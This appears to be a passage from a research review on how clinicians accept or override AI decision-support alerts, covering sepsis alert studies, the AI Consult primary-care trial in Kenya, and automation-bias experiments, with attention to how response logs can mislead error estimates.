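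After adjustment for other factors, providers were 28% more likely to dismiss the alert if the patient had atypical symptoms, meaning no more than one of three common signs: high lactate in the blood, an abnormal white cell count and an abnormal temperature. Without adjustment there was almost no difference, so this result depends on the statistical model. An early warning could be most useful for these patients, because staff are less likely to suspect sepsis without an alert.

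Providers were 46% more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who were more severely ill overall, and 31% less likely to dismiss them for patients over 70. In a very sick patient, another illness can explain the same abnormal results, and this may hide sepsis or give the provider a sound reason to doubt the alert. In Seoul, by contrast, doctors overrode fewer medication alerts for the sickest patients.

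Providers were also more likely to dismiss alerts between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m., even after adjustment for the patients' condition. Henry and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads in the evening and at night make dismissal seem quicker than completing the sepsis page. Their data give this explanation little support, since high numbers of recent admissions, their measure of workload, had no clear association with dismissal after adjustment for other factors. However, admissions are a crude measure because they don't show how many patients each provider was already treating or how many colleagues were on duty.

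There is also little sign of alert fatigue. When a unit had a high number of TREWS alerts over the previous day, a timely evaluation was about 6% less likely, but alert volume had no clear association with dismissal. Providers who had evaluated another alert in the past month, and those in the emergency department, were less likely to dismiss an alert for a patient with sepsis. The providers with recent experience may have learned to use the tool, or those who trusted it may have used it more.

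Restricting the analysis to patients who received antibiotics makes the sepsis diagnoses more reliable, but it leaves out some of the dismissals that matter most. It excludes cases in which a provider dismissed a correct alert and the patient then waited 25 hours for antibiotics or never received any. The 712 dismissals can show which alerts providers tended to reject among patients who were soon treated, but not what led to the longest delays.

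### Why the later diagnosis can mislead

A provider can be right to dismiss an alert for a patient who later develops sepsis. Providers responding to a TREWS alert record whether the patient has sepsis now, but the researchers' diagnosis can come later in the same encounter. For the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues found that the median time from the first alert to when patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from about two to ten hours across the four systems. A provider who answers "no" ten hours beforehand may be right about the patient's condition at that time, even though the alert's prediction is also right.

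Whether the override was wrong depends on how the alert's advice is interpreted. If the advice is "this patient has sepsis", the provider's answer is correct. If it is "watch this patient closely because sepsis is likely", the answer may still be a mistake, depending on what the provider did next. Dismissing the alert and checking the patient every hour is safer than dismissing it and going home, but both produce the same log entry.

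An alert can also come too late to be useful. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids or related tests before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers recalculated the first Epic model's performance using only scores from before certain points in the patient's stay:

| Scores included | Sepsis cases flagged | Alert precision | AUC |
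|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 79% | 16% | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 38% | 8% | 0.62 |
| Only those before criteria and before any sign of treatment | 20% | 5% | 0.47 |

Many of the model's apparent successes therefore came after clinicians had begun to act. Clinicians can order antibiotics and cultures routinely for a possible infection, so these orders do not prove that they had recognised sepsis. But a clinician who dismisses an alert because treatment has started may be rejecting a redundant message, even if the patient is later diagnosed with sepsis.

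Trainee doctors describe this problem in Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, a survey about an older, rule-based sepsis alert at a Pennsylvania hospital. Only 92 of 673 trainees answered, so the results may not represent the rest. Among the 67 who found the hospital's sepsis tools unhelpful in some way, 69% complained of alerts for patients already receiving sepsis treatment, and 75% complained of alerts for patients who were not septic. A third wanted a response option for "already being treated", and the lack of one would make any log of trainees' responses harder to interpret. COMPOSER has such an option, while TREWS displays the patient's treatment status but records the provider's answer only about the diagnosis.

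The criteria can also make a provider's wrong dismissal look right. TREWS researchers identified sepsis partly from orders that suggested an infection, so a patient whom nobody tests or treats after the dismissal may not be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their Sepsis-3 labels, which excluded any case of sepsis that was never treated.

A provider who confirms an alert may order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause. The patient then meets the criteria for sepsis because of those orders, and the confirmation looks correct. Prompt treatment might also prevent organ dysfunction in a patient with a real infection, who would then not meet the criteria, and a useful confirmation would look wrong.

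Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the four systems introduced the second version of Epic's sepsis model. This is only mildly reassuring because those hospitals already used alerts from the first version. If the old alerts had influenced cultures and antibiotic orders, replacing them might not change the sepsis rate.

Small changes in the diagnoses can move the TREWS error rate a long way:

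| Assumption | Wrong dismissals among patients with sepsis |
|---|---|
| Every later diagnosis is correct | 29% |
| A third of the 2,215 dismissed patients with sepsis did not yet have it | 22% |
| 5% of the other 15,384 dismissed patients had undetected sepsis | 36% |

The last two assumptions are invented, and both could be true at once. But the final row assumes only one missed case in every 20 dismissals that currently look right. To narrow this range, reviewers would need to examine a sample of confirmed and dismissed alerts, including alerts dismissed for patients who never met the criteria, using only what was known at the time.

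The 5,256 apparently wrong confirmations are even harder to assess, because a confirmation alone does not show what care followed. A wrong confirmation does little harm if the provider orders a blood test and changes course when the result is reassuring, but a long course of antibiotics for someone without an infection is more serious. Henry and colleagues say they lacked measures of whether TREWS led to unnecessary antibiotics and left that to later work. Boussina and colleagues likewise did not study the effect of COMPOSER on patients without sepsis.

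### Precision per encounter and per prediction

An analyst has to decide what one alert is before counting wrong dismissals. Sepsis software rescores a patient many times, so the precision of those scores depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions.

The same software can have very different precision on the same patients, depending on how its predictions are counted. In a hypothetical example, two patients each get a new score every 15 minutes. The first crosses the alert threshold at 8 a.m., stays above it and meets the sepsis criteria at 8 p.m. The second stays above it for three days and never develops sepsis. If each encounter is counted once, one of the two alerts is correct, so precision is 50%. If each score is counted as a prediction that sepsis will begin within four hours, only 16 of the 336 high scores are correct, so precision is about 5%.

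Studies of Epic's second version show a similar drop. Wong and colleagues analysed 227,091 encounters, with each health system's cutoff score set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 encounters at Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals in the Boston area. It uses a cutoff score of 25, which Epic recommended for initial tests.

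| Health system | Alert score | Precision per encounter | Precision per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 2% within 4 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 2% within 4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 4% within 4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 2% within 4 hours |
| Tufts Medicine | 25 | 14.5% | 4% within 8 hours |

At Tufts, the choice of counting unit changes the number of false alerts per correct one from six to 24. Precision also depends on how much time is allowed for sepsis to appear. Wong and colleagues found that precision per prediction rose to between 3% and 5% when they allowed 12 hours, and to between 13% and 26% when they counted sepsis at any later point in the stay.

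These differences also affect estimates of human error. Suppose clinicians at the Oregon hospital dismissed 1,000 alerts. If each alert was the first for a different patient, about 260 dismissals would be wrong by the encounter measure, but if the software showed every high score as a separate alert, only about 20 would be wrong by the four-hour measure. An analyst who took the precision from one count and the dismissals from the other would get a meaningless error rate.

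Tuttle and colleagues also found that the usual encounter-level method can make the software look more accurate than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, which left out any earlier false alerts. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the software had less time to raise a false alarm about them. The AUC was 0.86 by encounter but 0.62 by prediction.

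The Tufts team had the advantage of testing the model in silent mode, so clinicians did not see its scores. The sepsis label still depended on whether clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, but the model could not have influenced those orders, whereas the live alerts at Wong's four sites could have.

Hospitals rarely show clinicians every high score. They often mute the alert for several hours after it appears, which reduces interruptions but can hide later, more useful warnings. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the prediction-level AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. Patients who developed sepsis often had an early alert that came too long before onset to count as correct, and muting then suppressed the alerts closer to onset. Wong and colleagues also simulated eight hours of muting and found that it substantially reduced the number of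 alerts, but precision remained low.

Muting also changes what a recorded response means. After a nurse selects "No infection suspected", COMPOSER sends no alerts for eight hours. If sepsis becomes apparent in the fifth hour, the log contains no new decision to assess. Counting the original response as an error would hold the nurse responsible for information that arrived later, while leaving it out would hide that the response had muted the alerts. A risk analyst could treat the response and the missed opportunity to reconsider as separate events, but would need the hourly scores as well as the alert log.

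### Whether patients did better after clinicians accepted alerts

Even where outcome studies report encouraging results from accepting sepsis alerts, they do not justify concluding that dismissing an alert was a mistake.

Patients with sepsis received their first antibiotic order sooner when a provider confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when providers dismissed it or did not evaluate it in time. Henry and colleagues estimated a median difference of 1.85 hours after adjustment. A later TREWS study found that prompt confirmation was associated with 18.7% lower mortality in relative terms, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. Two of the TREWS researchers, Katharine Henry and Suchi Saria, are entitled to revenue under a licence agreement with Bayesian Health, which Saria founded.

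The same pattern could appear even if confirming the alert had no benefit, because providers could both treat obvious cases sooner and confirm their alerts more often. Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis and receive antibiotics after two hours, while another 100 have unusual symptoms and receive them after five hours, regardless of how providers respond to the alert. If providers confirm the alerts for 90 of the obvious cases and 40 of the unusual ones, patients whose alerts were confirmed wait an average of 2.9 hours, and those whose alerts were dismissed wait 4.6 hours.

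Henry and colleagues adjusted for severity, symptoms, time of day and other factors, which removes some of the confounding, but they could not adjust for everything a provider saw at the bedside. A provider who already suspects sepsis is likely both to confirm the alert and to order antibiotics, so the confirmation may reflect the decision to treat rather than cause it. A slow response may also come from an overwhelmed team, as Freethink points out, and such a team's patients could fare worse with or without an alert.

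The comparison also covers only patients who turned out to have sepsis, which a provider facing an alert does not yet know. Seven in eight of the TREWS alerts that providers dismissed were for patients who never met the sepsis criteria, and the studies offer no evidence that confirming those alerts would have helped. Most dismissals could therefore have been right, even though patients with sepsis had better outcomes when providers confirmed their alerts.

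One of the responses nurses can give to a COMPOSER alert, "Sepsis treatment/workup in progress", records that care is already under way. Boussina and colleagues found that, after adjustment, patients with sepsis whose nurse chose "Will notify MD immediately" received antibiotics an average of 20 hours sooner after arrival than those whose nurse did not acknowledge the alert. The difference was 19 hours for "Sepsis treatment/workup in progress", even though that response starts nothing new. Much of the apparent benefit of notifying a physician could therefore come from differences between the patients.

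Comparing all patients before and after a hospital introduces an alert avoids some of this selection, because it does not group patients by how clinicians responded. After UC San Diego introduced COMPOSER, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, while a statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without it. Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived over five months. The 95% interval for the reduction is 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points, or roughly 3 to 40 patients.

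Mortality before the introduction was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 percentage points. More than half of the estimated benefit depends on the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

The number of alerts raises a further doubt. COMPOSER produced about 235 a month, or roughly 1,100 over the period, while 1,152 patients had sepsis. If the 20.1% precision from earlier work held, only about 225 alerts were for patients with sepsis. At the predicted death rate, about 26 of those patients would have died, and the alerts would have had to prevent 22 of those deaths. The precision may have been much higher, since the team had adjusted the tool during its silent trial. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis. If so, some of the benefit came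 from patients for whom no nurse accepted or dismissed an alert.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) evaluates Epic's model using 101,138 hospital encounters, 14,254 of them after the alerts became visible to clinicians in August 2024. Mortality among all patients was 1.21%, compared with the 1.82% predicted by models trained on earlier data. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected, at 43.5% compared with 47.0%, which is evidence that sepsis alerts don't necessarily increase antibiotic use.

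The mortality result amounts to preventing a third of all expected deaths in the hospital, which looks too large to come from sepsis alerts alone. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, patients with sepsis accounted for 36% to 54% of deaths. If the proportion was similar here, the alerts would have had to prevent about 60% to 90% of deaths among patients with sepsis. Sepsis was also less common after the alerts appeared, and the later period ran only from August to December, so the patients or their care may have changed in ways the models did not account for.

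A randomised trial can deal with these differences by assigning similar patients to care with or without the alert. Boussina and colleagues cite a small single-centre trial of Epic's sepsis score in which patients in the alert group had more days alive and out of hospital over 28 days. Such a trial measures the average effect of showing the alerts, including those that clinicians dismiss. A very useful tool whose correct alerts clinicians often reject could produce the same benefit as a less useful one whose correct alerts they nearly always act on. Researchers would still have to judge the individual responses to learn how often clinicians responded wrongly.

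## A primary care AI assistant whose visits were independently graded

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study from Kenya of AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model to look for mistakes in a clinician's notes. Outside physicians graded clinic visits without knowing that software had also checked them. The study also logged the warnings that clinicians without the tool would have received, so an analyst can compare the log with the physicians' grades and with visits where nobody saw any advice.

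### What clinicians and graders saw

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years plus an internship and can diagnose and prescribe on their own. When a clinical officer finishes a field in the health record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the assistant AI Consult sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, though they can then leave their decision unchanged.

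From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Some clinicians left before the study began, and the analysis covers 57 with the tool and 49 without it. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579. The first month was an induction period, and the main comparison began on 1 March.

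A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read the notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, and scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. In the main period, they found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits by clinicians without the tool and 29% of visits by clinicians with it, a relative reduction of 16%. They also found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI funded the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

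### Warnings that nobody saw

Penda used the log to track which visits "started red" and which were "left in red". A visit started red if the first check in any category, such as history or treatment, was red, and it was left in red if the last check in any category was red. If a clinician changes a prescription after a warning, the software checks it again and the colour may change. So a visit left in red is roughly an override, and a warning that turns yellow or green is roughly an acceptance.

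For the comparison group, AI Consult ran in silent mode and stored the colours without showing them.

| Measure | Clinicians with the tool | Comparison group, warnings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Started red | Fell from 45% to 35% | Steady at 45–50% |
| Left in red | Fell from 35–40% to 20% | 35–40% at first, then 40% |

At the start of the study, 45% of visits with the tool started red and 35–40% ended red. The comparison group, whose clinicians couldn't see the warnings, had a similar drop, probably because clinicians add details to their notes as a visit goes on. Most of the early "acceptances" would have happened anyway, but someone with only the log of visits with the tool would conclude that clinicians were acting on some of the warnings. By the end of the study, 40% of visits in the comparison group ended red, compared with only 20% of those with the tool. Because the comparison group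 had hidden warnings, it is reasonable to credit this gap to the tool and the coaching that came with it.

Silent mode also helps rule out other explanations for the fall in visits that started red. Penda was still adjusting the tool's instructions during the first month, and looser rules or healthier patients would have reduced red warnings in both groups. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid common mistakes before any warning appeared. These clinicians may also have learned what to include in their notes to avoid a red warning. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, which could have changed what the notes contained at the first check.

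Both groups worked in the same clinics, so the comparison group was not fully isolated. One clinician described a "ripple effect" on the notes of colleagues without the tool, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

A red warning can also remain because the clinician never saw it. During the induction period, warnings did not appear reliably and the system did not yet track acknowledgements. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult produced several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Penda could not determine whether the clinician had seen them.

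### Final colours compared with the grades

Korom and colleagues compared the final colour in each category with the physicians' grade for the same category:

| Graded errors in | Left red | Left yellow | Left green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Visits with an unresolved red warning about the diagnosis had more than twice the error rate of visits marked green. This difference would help a clinic decide which charts to review first. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relation to the grade.

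The same figures also show that a visit left in red can't automatically be counted as a human error, since graders found no diagnostic error in 54% of the visits left red for diagnosis. Some clinicians had good reasons to leave a warning in place. One complained that the tool gave red warnings for injections even after it was documented in the notes that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

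A fifth of green visits also had a diagnostic error. Korom and colleagues do not report how many visits were each colour, but the widths of their confidence intervals imply roughly 300 red, 1,400 yellow and 1,250 green for diagnosis. If these estimates are right, only about one in six diagnostic errors was in a visit left red, and green visits had more diagnostic errors in total than red ones.

The 46.2% also doesn't measure how likely a clinician who rejects a warning is to be wrong. The rates appear to combine both groups, so many of the red visits would have come from clinicians who saw no warning. The grade and the warning may also concern different problems. If the software flagged a missing second diagnosis and the grader thought the main diagnosis was wrong, the visit would still count as a red warning with an error.

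### Clearing a warning by editing the notes

The tool and the coaching halved the share of visits left in red, but graded diagnostic errors fell by only about a sixth. The two measures cover different things, so one can fall more than the other. Clinicians can also clear a warning without improving the patient's care, because AI Consult reads only the notes. For example, missing vital signs trigger a red warning, which a clinician can clear by taking the patient's temperature or by typing in a plausible number. The log would be the same in both cases.

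After the induction period, Penda told each clinician with the tool their left-in-red rate and how they ranked against their peers, which gave them a reason to clear warnings. The rate for the clinician at the 10th percentile then fell from 20% to zero. Some clinicians with a rate of zero may have been excellent, but anyone who clears every red warning also clears the mistaken ones, possibly by accepting wrong advice. Other clinicians used to complete their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. In those visits, correcting the prescription in the record might not have changed what the patient took home.

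There is some evidence that the notes improved more than the care. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Korom and colleagues also had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, grade the visits. It found 46% fewer history errors and 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians who graded visits found 32% and 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to improve it. Clinicians who had worked with one language model for weeks may have learned to write notes that another would grade well.

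### Graders who did not examine the patient

The physicians on the panel also saw only the notes. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. She had heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. If she had never listened to the heart, the notes would not have mentioned the sound, and a grader might have found nothing wrong with the visit.

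Two physicians independently graded 1,387 of the visits, and they often disagreed about whether there was a diagnostic error (kappa 0.23). If about 31% of visits had an error, they disagreed on roughly one visit in three, and when one physician found an error, the other agreed only about half the time. Random disagreement makes red and green visits look more alike than they are, so the true difference in risk may be larger than it appears in the table. Some of the errors recorded in green visits may also be grading mistakes.

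In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether the grader has met the patient. Community health workers at two clinics in Nigeria wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined and treated the same patient, and later assessed both plans without being told which was which. These physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones.

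Academic physicians then reviewed the written records of 59 of these patients. They found errors in the revised plans 16 percentage points less often than in the originals. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients found a difference of only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues had chosen these patients because their plans had large or changing harm ratings, so the figures do not describe the whole group. The academic physicians may have been right, since they had more training and gave more weight to treating high blood pressure. But Penda's graders also judged care from written records without examining the patients, so their grades may overstate how much care improved.

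### Response logs from similar tools

Clinicians' ratings of the advice are a poor guide to how they respond to it. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* covers an earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open by pressing a button. They rated the advice in 31% of cases, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Yet physicians who reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 found that in 62% of them, clinicians had made no changes in response to the advice.

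*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) is unusual because it counts both the harmful advice clinicians adopted and the helpful advice they didn't act on. The software made potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and clinicians fully or partly adopted them in 67 (58%). By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of beneficial advice. The two rates are hard to compare, so they don't show that clinicians preferred bad advice to good. An audit of the most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. A clinician "adopts" that advice by doing nothing, but has to change the plan to act on helpful advice.

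In the Nigerian study, health workers followed 34% of the model's recommendations. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model to sort the recommendations by whether they would bring the plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed 37% of those that would and 34% of those that would move it further away. If the physician's plan was always right, health workers wrongly rejected 63% of good recommendations and wrongly accepted 34% of bad ones. But physicians also made mistakes, such as failing to order a test for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia.

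The largest set of judged responses comes from a randomised trial of a later version of AI Consult, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. They also judged whether clinicians were justified in how far they followed each one:

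| Clinician followed the advice | Warnings | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Not at all | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel faulted 92% of the outright rejections, whereas reviewers in Seoul approved nearly all the overrides they examined. Much of that difference is due to the alerts, since most of the Seoul warnings were irrelevant. More than half of the Kenyan responses were partial, a category that a log with only "accepted" and "overridden" can't record. If partial responses count as acceptances, clinicians accepted 77% of the warnings and the panel faulted 65% of those acceptances. If they count as overrides, clinicians overrode 80% and the panel faulted 87% of those overrides.

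The 92% approval of the warnings is compatible with the 2025 finding that fewer than half of the visits left red for diagnosis had a diagnostic error. The trial panel judged whether the software's advice was sound, while the 2025 graders judged the visit without seeing the advice. A reminder to record a missing temperature can be sound even if the diagnosis is correct. Reading the advice may also have made the panel more inclined to agree with it.

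The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. They also switched the tool off for the control group instead of running it silently, so the trial cannot show how many red warnings clinicians would have resolved without seeing them.

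## Experiments in which the right answer is known

In an experiment, researchers choose which advice will be wrong or check the advice against a known answer. They can therefore count wrong acceptances, wrong overrides, and the mistakes clinicians make when the software gives no warning. Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead a clinician to follow a false alert or to overlook a danger because no alert appeared.

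### Simulated prescribing with correct, missing and false alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients each. Every patient's list of requested drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software warned about the dangerous drug. For another three, it missed that drug and warned about a safe one. For the last three, it gave no alerts, and the students knew it was not checking. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check.

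| Share of scenarios in which students | No software checks | Correct alert | Danger missed, false alert shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

These results fill in the four cells that a hospital log leaves blank. Students overrode 8.3% of correct alerts and accepted 64.3% of false ones. They missed 78% of dangerous drugs when the software failed to warn them, but they also missed about half when they knew it was not checking, so automation bias accounts for only 29 of the 78 percentage points.

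A response log from this experiment would contain 694 alerts, about half of them false, and roughly 155 overrides (22%). The logged responses would include 257 errors, made up of 28 wrong overrides and 229 wrong acceptances. But the students prescribed another 277 dangerous drugs that had triggered no alert, so more than half of the errors would be missing from the log.

The reasons students typed only partly showed whether they were right to reject an alert. Those who rightly rejected a false alert often wrote that the drug reference listed no such problem. Some who wrongly rejected a correct alert wrote that the patient regularly took the drug, but students also gave that reason for rejecting false alerts.

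### Deliberately wrong predictions

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) tested how AI predictions affected clinicians' diagnoses of the causes of breathing failure. Clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%, according to The Hospitalist. It rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations showed that the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but they did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

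The effect can be much larger. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

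Intensive-care doctors resisted bad advice far better in a physical simulation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025) placed 38 physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI system. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are counted.

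The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, but those overrides were not necessarily wrong, because doctors do not know the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis, and a safe dose can still be a poor one. The researchers made the unsafe doses extreme, so they caution that the study may overestimate how often physicians would stop unsafe doses.

Even when researchers know every right answer, the figure they report may not be an error probability. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged, with and without AI advice, whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). But the 560 include assessments in which this error was impossible, because the advice was correct or the expert was wrong from the start. The error probability would be 38 divided by the number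 of assessments in which an initially correct expert received wrong advice.

The same problem affects *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, in which clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing diagnostic software's answer. They initially disagreed with the software 499 times and switched to its answer in 395 of those cases. The switches were right 96% of the time. When clinicians rejected the software's answer, their final diagnosis was right 32% of the time.

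In the ear study, clinicians accepted only 16 wrong answers from the software, but the software was not often wrong. It was certainly wrong in those 16 cases and in 33 others where a clinician rejected its answer and gave the right one. In another 71 cases, a clinician rejected its answer and gave a wrong one, so the software's answer could have been right or also wrong. Clinicians therefore accepted between 13% and 33% of the software's wrong answers (16 out of a total between 49 and 120).

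### Flawed advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. These physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those who received error-free recommendations.

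Those averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered accuracy by about 29 points in the other cases. But only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the trial does not give a rate of wrong acceptance. A physician who ignored the tool could reach the right diagnosis without rejecting any advice.

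*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared physicians' diagnoses when they saw the software's wrong advice with their diagnoses when it was hidden, much as Penda hid advice in silent mode. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the researchers randomly chose which consultations displayed the assistant's suggestions. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) with visible suggestions and 19 of 47 (40%) with hidden ones.

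A log would record a wrong-acceptance rate of 57%, although physicians would probably have made most of the same mistakes anyway. The researchers chose difficult cases, in which a doctor and a computer may reach the same wrong diagnosis. After adjustment, the difference was 17 points (95% interval −3 to 37), so it could be due to chance. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

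In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded the answers of 46 dermatology physicians to 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them change their own. The study did not randomise or plant errors. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians failed to adopt the correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases (36%) where they were wrong and the model was right, and abandoned it in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they were right and the model was wrong.

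Physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the answer, so some may have found a source convincing because the answer had already persuaded them.

The error probability also depends heavily on which cases count as opportunities for error. In the study, the model gave 644 correct answers, and physicians ended with a wrong answer after 67 of them, or 10%. The 36% figure covers only cases in which the physician's first answer was wrong. It is closer to the situation of a doctor who sees a correct alert after ordering a drug, while the 10% is closer to sepsis alerts, since the clinician may already suspect sepsis.

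### When the software withholds its prediction

Selective prediction hides predictions that are likely to be wrong, so that clinicians cannot accept them. Developers usually estimate its benefit by assuming that when a prediction is hidden, clinicians decide as they would have without any software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

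The clinicians chose treatments for real cases of acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. A patient can have any combination of these, and each has its own treatment, so every case required three decisions, one for each cause. Clinicians worked on three cases alone, then on six with a model that scored the likelihood of each cause.

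In three of those six cases, the researchers had marked at least one score as potentially harmful. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked ones. To imitate an imperfect filter, they also withheld some correct scores, which made up about 11% of those withheld. For the treatment decisions affected, the results were:

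| | Clinician alone | Inaccurate AI shown | Inaccurate AI withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (treating a condition the patient did not have) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (not treating a condition the patient had) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

A wrongly high score gives clinicians a reason to treat a condition the patient does not have. When the score was hidden, false positives fell back to about the level of clinicians working alone. Clinicians missed as many cases when a wrongly low score was hidden as when they saw it, although by the same reasoning hiding it should have reduced missed cases.

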